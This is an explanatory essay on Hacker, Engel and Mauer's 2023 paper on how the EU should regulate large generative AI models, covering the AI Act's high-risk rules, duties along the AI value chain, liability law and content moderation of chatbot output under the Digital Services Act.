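# Hacker, Engel and Mauer's "Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models" (2023)

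## Why the authors opposed high-risk rules for whole models

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) is a law paper by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer on how the European Union should regulate large generative AI models (LGAIMs), such as ChatGPT, which writes text, and Stable Diffusion, which makes images. They wrote it while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Their main objection was that the drafts at the time imposed the law's strict high-risk duties on the model itself, however it was used. They wanted those duties to fall on whoever puts a model to a high-risk use. For the models themselves, they proposed a shorter list of duties, plus content moderation rules like those for social networks.

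Hacker was professor for law and ethics of the digital society at the European New School of Digital Studies, where Mauer was a student assistant. Engel was a senior research fellow at Heidelberg University. The argument first appeared in a blog post, *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), which Hacker and Engel published with Theresa List on 20 January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT came out. The post ran on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, and ChatGPT wrote parts of its technical section, which are in italics. The paper followed on the preprint server arXiv on 5 February. The authors revised it as the negotiations went on, reaching a third version by 9 February and an eighth by 12 May. In March, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) also published a short summary, under the paper's title, on the University of Oxford's law faculty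 blog. They presented the paper in June at FAccT, the main computer science conference on fairness and accountability, and it appears on pages 1112 to 1123 of the proceedings.

### What the Council had drafted

The AI Act sorts AI by the risk of its use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, but imposes heavy duties on them: a risk management system, data quality checks, technical documentation, human oversight and performance testing. Some lower-risk uses carry only transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest largely unregulated.

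The Act's high-risk rules assume that a system has an "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider has in mind for it, including its context. CEE Legal Matters, a legal news site, explains that this concept comes from EU product safety law and doesn't suit a system that can do almost anything. A program that ranks CVs has a high-risk intended purpose, but ChatGPT has no intended purpose in that sense, so its maker would have escaped nearly all the high-risk duties under the Commission's 2021 proposal. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) wanted this gap closed, as they wrote in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*.

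The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved to close this gap. In May 2022 the French presidency added rules on "general-purpose AI systems", and on 6 December 2022 the Council adopted a full negotiating position that included them as Articles 4a to 4c. The trade association Bitkom reprinted the three articles with its own edits in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), where the mechanism is easy enough to follow.

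Article 4a covered every general-purpose system, including those sold only as pre-trained models for others to fine-tune. Under Article 4b, if such a system *may* be used for a high-risk purpose, or as a component of a high-risk system, it had to meet the high-risk requirements. Wherever those requirements referred to the intended purpose, Article 4b substituted possible high-risk use. A developer who had never thought about hiring would therefore be in the same position as one selling a hiring tool, if the model could be used for hiring. Article 4c exempted providers who had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

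The criticism needs qualifying because the duties would not have applied directly. According to the Council of the EU's press release on its general approach (2022), the Commission would first have passed an implementing act (a piece of secondary legislation) specifying how the requirements applied to general-purpose systems. Before that, it would have held a consultation, carried out an impact assessment and considered technical feasibility. It would have had 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to pass the implementing act.

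### Three objections to that draft

Hacker, Engel and Mauer first objected to the Council's definition of a general-purpose system, which they thought much too broad. It covered systems meant to perform "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition", and also listed translation, question answering and some others. Read literally, this includes a program that can only recognise objects in photographs, because many products could use it. Hacker and colleagues argued that generality should mean breadth in what a system can do. Being usable in many products does not show such breadth, since very simple algorithms are too.

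Hacker, Engel and Mauer were right about the definition's wording, but it is less clear whether its breadth is a fault. Gebru and her co-authors praised the same definition for being broad, and one of their examples weakens the paper's case. A face recogniser can score well on its test set overall and still do much worse for racial and gender minorities, so even a narrow system can have a flaw that affects every product using it. The definition's breadth is a problem mainly because of the rules the Council attached to it. If the Council had required only a page of documentation, hardly anyone would have objected to including an image recogniser.

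The paper's main objection concerns risk management. Article 9 of the draft obliged a provider to identify and address the risks that a system posed to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a CV-ranking tool, this is laborious but finite. According to the January post, the provider of an LGAIM would have to list every possible application, consider the risks to every relevant right in each, and develop a mitigation for all of them. In the authors' examples, a model might rank job applicants, where the danger is discrimination, or draft letters to hospital patients from their files, where the danger is a medical error. These two uses need different test data, thresholds and reviewers, and the list of further uses has no obvious end. The post added that the more capable a model is, the less likely its provider is to be able to comply.

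The authors also did not think Article 4c would help. A company that releases a general chatbot to millions of people knows that some of them will use it to screen applicants. Because it has reason to expect this misuse, forbidding it in the terms of service would not be in good faith. Virtually every LGAIM would therefore be high-risk and remain so.

Gebru and colleagues read the same article in the opposite way. They feared that nearly all developers would escape the rules by burying a disclaimer in the documentation and passing all responsibility to their customers, much as websites have done with unread privacy notices. The paper's reading fits the text better, and Bitkom's edits support it. The association wanted an exclusion to fail only where the supplier actively promoted high-risk uses, which it would have had little reason to request if the existing clause already offered an easy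 exemption. But Gebru and colleagues may well have been right about practice, because somebody has to prove bad faith, and a regulator with few staff might not try.

The implementing act weakens this second objection, because the Commission could have used it to reduce Article 9 to duties a model developer can meet, and the Council had told it to consider feasibility. The authors were criticising the default, which was the full set of duties before any reduction. That criticism was fair, since nothing in the draft guaranteed how much the Commission would reduce them. Bitkom had nearly the same complaint, that the arrangement left the central question to an administrative body after the legislators had finished their work.

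The third objection was that the rules would harm competition, because large companies can pay for compliance departments and small developers and volunteers cannot. The January post argued that non-commercial open-source developers would often find compliance prohibitively expensive and could be held liable if a "high-risk" model made a mistake, such as an unnoticed translation error. It also warned that if developers kept their best models out of the EU, European firms would build their hiring and hospital tools on weaker models that had probably been vetted less, so the law would make those tools less safe.

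This argument is plausible, but it supports less than the authors concluded. An exemption can deal with the open-source problem while keeping duties for other models. The Parliament's drafts from February 2023 already had one. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reported that the Act would not apply to open-source systems until someone put them into service or sold them. Moving the duties downstream also shifts the cost of compliance to the firms that build on the models. Gebru and colleagues observed that these firms are scattered and often small, while the developers of general-purpose models include some of the richest companies in the world. A start-up making a hiring tool has to meet the high-risk duties under either scheme. Under the authors' scheme, it gets less help from the model's developer unless the law requires the developer to cooperate, which the authors also proposed.

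### The Parliament's plan and the birthday invitation

On 6 February 2023, the day after the first version of the paper appeared, the two members of the European Parliament steering the AI Act circulated a new list of high-risk uses. According to Competition Policy International's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments To AI Act*, which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, generative AI would count as high-risk where it produced text that people could mistake for human writing, unless a human had reviewed the text. Hacker, Engel and Mauer responded in a revision, and by the April version the paper had a section on the proposal.

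A host who asks ChatGPT for a birthday party invitation will get fluent text that the guests will assume the host wrote. If the host sends it unread, it meets the description of high-risk output because a machine wrote it, it passes for human writing, and nobody has reviewed it. Yet about the worst that can happen is a wrong address. If the host glances over it first, the exception for reviewed text applies, even though the text and the model are the same and the risk is almost unchanged.

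Someone could also use the same model to write several hundred hateful posts about a minority, read each one carefully, improve a few and publish them. The exception would cover this campaign because a human reviewed every post, even though the review probably made the campaign more effective. Human review is a decent safeguard against a machine's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a person who means harm. Hacker and colleagues used this example and the previous one to show that the rule caught harmless text and let through the text that legislators were worried about.

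Two more objections follow from the authors' wider position. First, the plan repeated the Council's error of attaching the high-risk label to a general ability, here the ability to write convincingly, when the danger depends on the use. The label therefore brought back all the problems with Article 9. Second, high-risk rules were the wrong tool for mass-produced fake news and hate speech, which are problems of content. A risk management file on every conceivable high-risk use would do little to stop a model from producing a particular hateful text. In their March summary, the authors instead wanted to extend parts of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to the models.

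A developer also has to know before release whether its system is high-risk, but it finds out only later, if ever, whether users read the output before sending it. The invitation example may exaggerate the problem, because the Parliament's drafts also made the listed systems high-risk only if they posed a *significant* risk of harm. An app that only wrote invitations would presumably not have met that condition. ChatGPT might have, since the test applied to the system and the same system can write the hate campaign.

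### Screws and spacecraft

The authors proposed instead that high-risk duties apply only when a model is put to a high-risk use. Anyone who deploys an LGAIM to score CVs should manage the risks of scoring CVs, and the model's developer should not have to manage the risks of every possible use. They compared this to product safety, where a screw must meet aerospace standards only if it goes into a spacecraft. Their January post used combat aircraft as the example and added that if every screw had to be good enough for a fighter plane, nobody could afford to assemble an IKEA shelf.

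Other scholars shared this intuition. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) recommends that regulators focus on specific tasks for most purposes, on the grounds that harm often arises when people interact with AI and less often during training. The recommendation applies only "until further evidence is gathered", and supporters of high-risk rules for whole models thought they already had that evidence.

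The fullest case made in 2023 for regulating the models themselves was an April policy brief by Gebru, Hanna, Kak and their co-authors. They included people from the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, both research organisations critical of the large technology companies, and from the Mozilla Foundation. According to the AI Now Institute, more than 50 people and institutions signed the brief. It argued that some harms are already in the model when it leaves the developer. Models produce hate speech about women and about sexual, racial and religious minorities because such speech is in the data they learned from. They memorise phone numbers, addresses and medical documents and can reproduce them. Gebru and colleagues held that such harms occur regardless of what a downstream firm does with the model, and that only changes to the model itself can address them. Downstream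 firms mostly cannot see the training data, let alone change it. If the law covers only applications, the developer earns money from every use without being accountable for any of them.

A firm that builds on a model can reduce some of the harm by filtering the model's output, restricting it to a narrow job or fine-tuning it further. But a filter that blocks a phone number leaves the number in the model, and another product built on the same model may reveal it. A flaw in the model also carries over to every product built on it. Hacker, Engel and Mauer mentioned, in an argument about energy use, that a single model might serve a thousand applications. If so, a thousand firms will each be patching, some of them badly, a defect that one developer could have fixed once.

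The comparison with screws has limits. A spacecraft builder can measure a screw, pull it until it breaks and reject the batch, but the buyer of a language model has no comparable way to inspect it. A screw's maker is also responsible for bad steel, whether the screw ends up in a rocket or a bookshelf. Finally, product safety law presupposes that a product has a purpose, and screws have one, which is to fasten things. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) treat foundation models, the broad models on which others build, as models "without an intended purpose", and their subtitle likens the EU's effort to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

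The analogy fits harms that depend on the setting. A hiring tool's cut-off may shut out qualified applicants, depending on the job, the applicants and where the cut-off is set. A mistake in a patient's letter may do damage if no doctor reads it first. The duties belong with the deployer, who knows most of these details, because the developer knows none of them. The Council's draft did require the impossible of developers for these harms.

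The argument against high-risk rules for whole models applies poorly to defects that come from the training data, such as learned slurs and stereotypes or memorised medical records. The clearest case is the collection of the data. A company that scrapes people's photographs without their consent wrongs them before anyone deploys a model, and no later user can put that right.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer had recognised much of this before the brief came out. They made an exception for discrimination to their principle against regulating the model itself. They wanted developers to follow a version of the AI Act's rules on training data, because bias can be tackled there "at its roots". They also accepted that data protection law applies to the model, and were particularly concerned about attacks that reconstruct its training data. Both sides therefore thought that developers should have some duties,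 but they disagreed about how broad those duties should be. Gebru and colleagues wanted due diligence on data and design as a general rule before any release, while Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted duties only for specific problems. The narrower approach costs less and is easier to comply with, but it covers only problems that someone has thought of in advance.

The aerospace analogy fits deliberate misuse worst. Aerospace rules work because companies that build spacecraft want a licence and will buy the right screws to get it. Someone running a hate campaign will not set up a risk management system, so a duty that begins with the use falls on a person who will ignore it. The developer is then often the only party the regulator can reach.

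## The duties proposed for developers, deployers and users

Hacker and colleagues wanted each duty to fall on the party able to carry it out, so they distinguished five roles. They illustrated most of them with a sportswear company, such as Adidas, that wants to design clothes with AI. Stability AI, which trained the image model Stable Diffusion, is the *developer*, and another firm, which fine-tunes the model for sportswear, is the *deployer*. Adidas is a *professional user* because its staff write the prompts and use the designs commercially. The customers who buy the clothes are *recipients*. A *non-professional user* is someone like a parent who has a chatbot write a birthday invitation. One company can have several roles, for instance if it trains a model and also fine-tunes it for a client.

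The final AI Act defines "deployer" differently, as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. Under that definition, Adidas would be the deployer, and the firm that fine-tuned the model would usually be a provider. The rest of this section uses the paper's definition.

### Three layers

The final version of the paper arranges the duties in three layers. First, minimum standards apply to every LGAIM. Second, the AI Act's full high-risk duties, including formal risk management, apply only to high-risk uses of a model. Third, cooperation rules require the parties along the AI value chain to give each other the information they need to comply. Hacker quotes this version at length in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (2023), a written statement for the German Bundestag. The April 2023 version doesn't have these layers. Hacker, Engel and Mauer added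 them after the European Parliament's draft of 9 May, which they described in the same three layers.

The main difference between the paper's proposals and the Parliament's draft is that the draft required risk management from the developer of every foundation model. Hacker, Engel and Mauer also opposed the draft's "fundamental rights impact assessment" for high-risk uses. They argued that fundamental rights are too vague to translate into technical requirements and generally bind the state, so private companies mostly cannot violate them. They preferred specific statutes, such as those on data protection and discrimination. Relying on these statutes would sacrifice little protection in hiring, because EU discrimination law already binds private employers, but more where no specific statute exists.

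### What every developer would owe

The minimum standards proposed in "Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models" include existing law on data protection, discrimination and product liability. The paper adds duties on transparency, training data, cybersecurity, sustainability and content moderation.

Developers and deployers would report where the training data came from and how they selected it, how well the model performs, and any incidents of harmful content and what they did about them. The Parliament's draft also required developers to disclose copyrighted training material. Hacker, Engel and Mauer accepted this requirement but worried about the cost, since even experts often disagree about whether copyright protects a given work. A developer that has processed 20 million images cannot have a lawyer look at each one. They proposed that developers list everything that may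 be under copyright and that artists who find their work on the list decide for themselves whether they have a claim. This makes the duty affordable, but the list only helps artists who can search it.

Where technically feasible, developers would also publish the model's greenhouse gas emissions. In earlier work that he quoted to the Bundestag, Hacker went further, proposing that developers compare types of model by climate footprint as well as performance, and choose the cleaner type where two performed about equally well. This would rarely change anything for large generative models. Hacker's example is a choice between deep learning and linear regression, a simple statistical method that cannot write an essay.

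The duty on training data comes from Hacker, Engel and Mauer's exception for discrimination. They thought discriminatory output unacceptable in every use, "even on birthday cards", so a developer can start work on the problem without knowing how its customers will use the model.

Developers would have to audit the training data for misrepresentation of protected groups and take feasible steps to correct it. How much effort is required would depend on the company's size and the type of material, such as a curated collection or posts scraped from Twitter. Hacker, Engel and Mauer suggested adding synthetic data. For example, a program could copy texts about nurses and doctors and swap the male and female names, so that the data includes both sexes in both jobs.

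The proposal would require both "representativeness and approximate balance", which can conflict. Most nurses are women, so data showing equal numbers of men and women would not be representative. The paper's example favours balance, which is sensible if the aim is to stop a model from repeating old stereotypes. Swapping names works better for sex than for religion or disability, which texts often don't mention. To audit for those, a developer may need sensitive personal data, whose use EU law tightly restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since relaxed this restriction by letting providers of any AI system or model process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not oblige them to look for bias.

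The cybersecurity duty would have extended rules from Article 15 of the draft AI Act, written for high-risk systems, to all LGAIMs. Hacker, Engel and Mauer also thought this risk was too important to leave to deployers.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer saw no need for a new data protection rule because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applied to developers. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal ground for processing personal data, which includes training a model on web pages that name people. A developer cannot ask everyone on the web for consent, so it usually has to argue that its legitimate interests outweigh those people's interests. If an attacker can make the model reproduce someone's details, the model itself arguably contains personal data. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, which supports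 the view that existing law already applied to developers. According to Kikuchi's *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024), the authority accused OpenAI of collecting users' data unlawfully and failing to keep minors from unsuitable material. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it in April after making changes, which according to Hacker apparently included age checks.

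### What users would owe

Professional users would have to disclose which parts of their public content were generated by a model or adapted from its output. Adidas, for example, would have to tell its customers that Stable Diffusion had generated a design. Hacker, Engel and Mauer admitted that this might be of little use to someone buying a shirt. They thought disclosure mattered more in journalism, research and education, where readers who know that a machine wrote a passage can check it or treat it with caution. They still wanted the duty to cover all professional users at first, to learn how recipients respond, and expected to drop it later for some sales and business dealings.

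Private users would have no duties. A parent who used AI to write an invitation would not have to tell the other parents, and people who post harmful material would probably ignore a disclosure rule. Hacker, Engel and Mauer were open to covering private posts on social media once tools could reliably detect AI content, because people who concealed their use of AI could then be fined on top of the ordinary penalties. They also wanted watermarks to help with enforcement, although Hacker warned the Bundestag that these might often be too easy to remove.

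Telling users that they are dealing with AI is less useful when the output is false. Li (2023), in *The Dark Side of ChatGPT*, criticised the draft AI Act's transparency rule, which would require providers to do this, because it doesn't help users distinguish true answers from invented ones. ChatGPT often produced reading lists of academic works that did not exist, and students who asked for one already knew that a machine had written it. Li added that more accurate models may increase the danger, because people who come to trust the answers stop checking them.

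Hacker and colleagues proposed a slightly more useful rule, since it also informs recipients. A newspaper reader may not know that a model wrote an article, so a label gives them new information. But it doesn't show which sentence is wrong, and the reader is less able to find out than the journalist. If most professional writing comes to involve models, the label will appear on accurate and invented text alike, and people will stop noticing it. Requiring the journalist to verify the text would address the error more directly. Li wanted models to help with verification by reminding users to check answers and referring medical and legal questions to authoritative sources.

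### Making the parties cooperate

Hacker, Engel and Mauer conceded that their approach poses a dilemma for high-risk uses. They did not give developers the high-risk duties because a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. But a deployer, who does know the use, often lacks the data and technical expertise to carry out those duties. They therefore proposed requiring developers and deployers to work together.

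The Council's draft already said that providers "shall" cooperate with users and give them the necessary information. "Shall" is normally a command in EU legislation, so the duty was less new than Hacker, Engel and Mauer suggested when they wrote that developers should be "compelled, and not merely encouraged". They also proposed a procedure for handling developers' obvious objection that the information is a trade secret.

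Suppose a start-up with ten employees fine-tunes a large model to score résumés and sells the tool to a supermarket chain. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the start-up has to manage the risk of discrimination. It knows the jobs and its own fine-tuning data, but it doesn't know what the underlying model learned about foreign surnames or career breaks from text the start-up has never seen.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer propose that a developer must help a start-up that deploys its model, if the developer authorised the deployment. The start-up could ask how the developer chose its training data and for the results of its bias tests. The developer may fear that the start-up will use the answers to build a rival model, so it can first require a non-disclosure agreement and a non-compete clause.

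Courts would back up these contracts with tools from US pre-trial discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. A judge could issue a protective order that exempts certain secrets from disclosure or allows access only on conditions, with possible administrative penalties for breaking confidentiality. The judge might also appoint a special master, a neutral reviewer who in this case could read the developer's full records and pass on only what is relevant to hiring.

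The companies would then put in writing who does what. Hacker, Engel and Mauer took this from Article 26 of the GDPR, which lets organisations that jointly control personal data divide their duties, as long as they disclose the essence of the arrangement. For example, the developer might audit the original training data, the start-up might test the scoring, and the supermarket might have people review rejections.

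Suppose the tool marks down women who took time off to raise children, and a rejected applicant sues. She has none of the five roles, since she neither uses the model nor receives its output. The authors called such people "affected persons" and wanted the companies to be jointly and severally liable to them. She could claim her whole loss from any liable company, which could then recover a share from the others. The authors expected the developer to bear much of the cost in the end if it had kept control by offering the model only through its own interface.

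A party's liability would extend only as far as its influence over the deployed model. Hacker, Engel and Mauer cited the *Fashion ID* case, which concerned an online clothes shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The EU's Court of Justice held the shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. Likewise, if the supermarket switched off the human review against instructions, it alone would be liable for the consequences.

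This limit is fair to the companies, but it undermines the purpose of joint liability, which is to stop each of them from sending the victim to the other. The applicant cannot know whether the bias came from the original data or from the fine-tuning. If the developer can reply that its influence ended when it handed over the model, she still doesn't know whom to sue. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the published agreement to state who is solely responsible for what, so that nobody sues the wrong company. But she had no say in that agreement, and the developer, as the strongest party, probably drafted it. Article 26 is more generous to victims, because it lets them exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, regardless of what the controllers have agreed.

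The start-up would also have trouble enforcing cooperation. Going to court costs money and takes months, and a small firm will hesitate to sue the supplier of the model its only product runs on. The developer can also simply forbid hiring uses in its terms of service and refuse to help, because it owes cooperation only for deployments it has authorised. The Council's draft had a good-faith test against such disclaimers, but the duty to cooperate that Hacker, Engel and Mauer propose does not include one.

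Open-source developers face the reverse problem. A licence that lets anyone use a model arguably authorises every deployment, so a few volunteers could owe help to thousands of firms, the kind of burden Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted to spare them. Good public reports under the minimum standards would ease both problems, since developers can use one document to answer the same question for every deployer. The court procedure would then be needed only for information the developer has good reason to keep secret.

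### Liability law since the paper

Hacker, Engel and Mauer expected civil liability to give these duties force, and two EU directives were pending in 2023. One, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. Hacker, Engel and Mauer used its rules on evidence as a second model for their protective orders.

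That directive never became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it in October. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but the proposal's prospects were already poor, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the official reason was the lack of any foreseeable agreement, and that the Commission would consider a revised proposal or another approach.

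The other directive, on defective products, did pass, as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault, but it exempts non-commercial open-source software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

Much of the directive resembles the paper's proposals. Companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, and one that has paid can seek recovery from the others. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume a defect unless the defendant rebuts this. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as a manufacturer itself. But modifications to which the manufacturer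 consents count as within its control, so a developer that invites customers to fine-tune its model probably remains liable alongside them. The directive also protects victims better than the published agreement proposed in the paper would, because no contract can limit a company's liability towards an injured person.

The rejected applicant gains almost nothing from the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover discrimination or the loss of a job opportunity. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will similarly be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The evidence rules don't help the start-up either, because they serve people claiming compensation in court, not firms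 trying to comply with the AI Act.

She can still bring a claim under national discrimination law, usually against the employer, or under the GDPR if someone misused her data. She cannot yet rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the European Union has postponed those duties for hiring tools until 2 December 2027.

The debate about new liability rules has reopened. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the Parliament, for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* They discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament was split later that month over bringing such rules back. A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger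 innovative when it explodes in their house, but product liability law already covers exploding chargers. An applicant wrongly rejected by a résumé tool is a stronger case for new rules.

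## Content moderation for AI-generated material

In the April 2023 version of the paper, Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued that the dispute about the AI Act was distracting legislators from hate speech and fake news, which were arguably more pressing. The EU had adopted its main law on such content, the Digital Services Act (DSA), in October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT came out. They believed that the DSA did not apply to chatbots.

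### What the DSA requires

The DSA regulates online intermediaries, which carry or store other people's content. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that an intermediary has no editorial control, so it doesn't have to monitor everything its users post and is liable for illegal posts only if it fails to act on notices about them.

Hosting services, which store content for their users, must therefore run a notice and action procedure. People report content they believe to be illegal, and the service reviews each report and removes the content if the report is correct. Hosting services that also spread content to the public, such as social networks, are called online platforms and have further duties. They must handle complaints about their decisions, offer out-of-court dispute settlement and suspend repeat offenders. They must also prioritize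 notices from trusted flaggers, which are bodies officially recognized for reporting illegal content.

The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, such as risks to elections or children, and undergo independent audits every year. They must also give approved researchers access to internal data. The companies choose their own auditors, however, which makes the audits less independent, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

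### Why chatbots seemed to fall outside it

The DSA recognises three kinds of intermediary: "mere conduits" such as internet access providers, caching services that store data briefly to speed up its transmission, and hosting services. ChatGPT is clearly not a conduit or a cache. A hosting service stores information "provided by, and at the request of" a user, and Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued that this doesn't describe a chatbot either, because the user provides only a prompt and the model writes the text. They also relied on the *L'Oréal* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a platform can stop being a neutral host merely by helping to promote its users' content, since a service that writes the content itself is even less neutral.

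This is convincing for the ChatGPT of early 2023, which could not yet search the web. Some experts still agreed much later. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* (October 2025), Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, said that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the three categories.

But the gap was mainly procedural. A company that isn't an intermediary lacks an intermediary's protection from liability, so national law on defamation or hate speech can apply to what its model writes. Hacker and colleagues accepted this but objected that national rules vary widely and mostly lack the DSA's fast procedures for getting content removed. They added that courts in different countries may not enforce each other's decisions, citing a German court that rejected a Polish judgment on speech because it conflicted with German constitutional guarantees.

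The DSA does cover a chatbot's text once someone posts it on a social network. But Hacker, Engel and Mauer saw a second gap, because the platform duties exclude closed groups on messaging services like WhatsApp and Telegram, where a lot of harmful material circulates. This gap still exists. For example, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the Commission applied the DSA's strictest rules to Snapchat's social network but not to its messaging service.

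The authors added that moderation after posting comes too late even on public networks, because people have already read and copied the text. The January 2023 post on Verfassungsblog states that "it is the creation that matters", which seems overstated. A fake news story does little damage until somebody spreads it, and spreading it is often harder than creating it. Botero Arcila (2023), in *Is it a Platform?*, mentions the view that people overrate the danger from AI disinformation because disinformation was already very cheap to produce. The argument is stronger for closed groups. Regulators can't moderate those without intruding on private messages, so the model may be the only place where they can intervene. Even intervening there fails if people run an open model on their own computers, where no provider sees the output.

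### How a notice would work

Hacker, Engel and Mauer propose combining reports from the public with a duty on engineers to respond. Suppose a customer of Anna Weber, a small-town baker, asks a chatbot about her, and it falsely replies that hygiene inspectors closed her shop in 2019. Weber or the customer reports the answer to the chatbot's contact point, which forwards the report to the developer, the deployer or both.

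A trusted flagger could also take up the case. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted to open this role to private individuals, volunteer coders and technically skilled NGOs, once they had registered with the authorities. Trusted flaggers would also look for problems themselves. In Weber's case, one flagger might ask the chatbot which bakeries in the town have failed inspections, to see whether the claim comes up again. Others would search the web for tricks that get around the chatbot's filters. Each would submit both the prompt and the output. This work amounts to safety testing for some very rich companies, and the proposal doesn't say who would pay for it.

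The engineers would have to respond to all notices, starting with those from trusted flaggers. They would change the model or block its output so that the reported prompt no longer produces the false claim, and then check for easy workarounds. If the chatbot had enough users, its provider would also have to assess risks and undergo audits, as very large platforms do.

The April version also placed a small duty on private users, although it exempted them from disclosing their use of AI. They would have to make their best efforts to spot flagrantly harmful output, such as openly discriminatory statements, and report it to the developer.

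Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought rules on moderating AI-generated content could more realistically go in the AI Act than in the DSA, because the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The European Parliament's draft required safeguards against illegal output. In May 2023 Hacker told the Bundestag that the draft needed more detail, including mandatory notice and action and trusted flaggers.

### There is no post to delete

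If a review site accepts Weber's complaint, it deletes the post and she can check that it has gone. A chatbot has no post to delete because, as Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform*, it generates each answer anew for each user. The next customer may word the question differently and still get the same false claim, and even the original prompt may produce it one day and not another.

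Hacker, Engel and Mauer partly anticipated this by asking engineers to block workarounds, but they were thinking of malicious users, and Weber's problem arises when honest customers ask ordinary questions. The engineers could block every answer that contains her name, but that would hide her bakery and affect every other Anna Weber. Retraining the model may or may not remove the claim. Having the chatbot look her up on the web before answering would probably help most, if the web pages are right.

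So a notice to a chatbot provider is closer to a bug report than to a takedown request. It is still useful, because the company may otherwise never learn of the error. But the law would need a different test of whether the error has been fixed. For example, the provider could ask the chatbot about Weber in a hundred different ways before and after the fix, and report how often the claim appeared. The proposal has no such test, so a provider could block a single sentence and close the case.

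Notice and action is much better suited to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish. If someone publishes one with instructions to slander Weber, OpenAI can delete it.

The proposal would also restrict freedom of expression. The DSA's notice and action procedure covers only illegal content. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted flaggers to report "harmful or otherwise problematic" output, a much wider category, since a lot of fake news is legal. When engineers block a kind of answer, they also affect everyone who might later ask for it, such as a novelist who wants dialogue for a bigoted character. Most of these people will never hear of the decision, whereas a removed post has an identifiable author who can complain.

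Hacker, Engel and Mauer praised the DSA's dispute procedures but left them out of the mechanisms they wanted for chatbots. That seems a mistake, because users should be able to challenge a refusal. Providers could also publish the kinds of request they block. Refusing a request is a milder restriction than deleting someone's post, because a novelist who is refused help with dialogue can still write it unaided. It becomes more serious as more people write and look things up through the same few chatbots.

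Little is known about how chatbots apply such restrictions. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), which covers chatbot moderation around elections across languages and interfaces, says it is "not self-evident" that ideas about content moderation carry over to chatbots. It argues that policymakers need more research on actual outputs to understand how this moderation works. This is a reason to start with the audits, which would produce some of the missing evidence.

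### Chatbots as search engines

Within months, Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, disputed the claim of a gap. In a quotation on the Berkman Klein Center's page on *Is it a Platform?* (2023), she argued that many of the risks of language models are risks to the information ecosystem, so existing content moderation law "can and should" address them at the outset. To avoid the hosting problem, she relied on the DSA's definition of an online search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". A written answer is a format, so a chatbot that searches the web can qualify even though it writes the answer itself.

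Under the DSA's definition, a search engine must also be an intermediary, but the DSA doesn't say which of the three kinds it is. Botero Arcila thought hosting was the most likely, because search engines store what users type. Lorente and Gardhouse agree, and they use the same idea to answer Hacker, Engel and Mauer. They concede that a chatbot's output isn't hosted content, but argue that users' prompts and custom GPTs are, since users provide both and want ChatGPT to keep them.

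This may be enough to make ChatGPT a hosting service, but it does little to help Weber. The false claim about her is in the output, and the stored prompt is only an innocent question about a bakery, so removing the prompt from the customer's history would achieve nothing.

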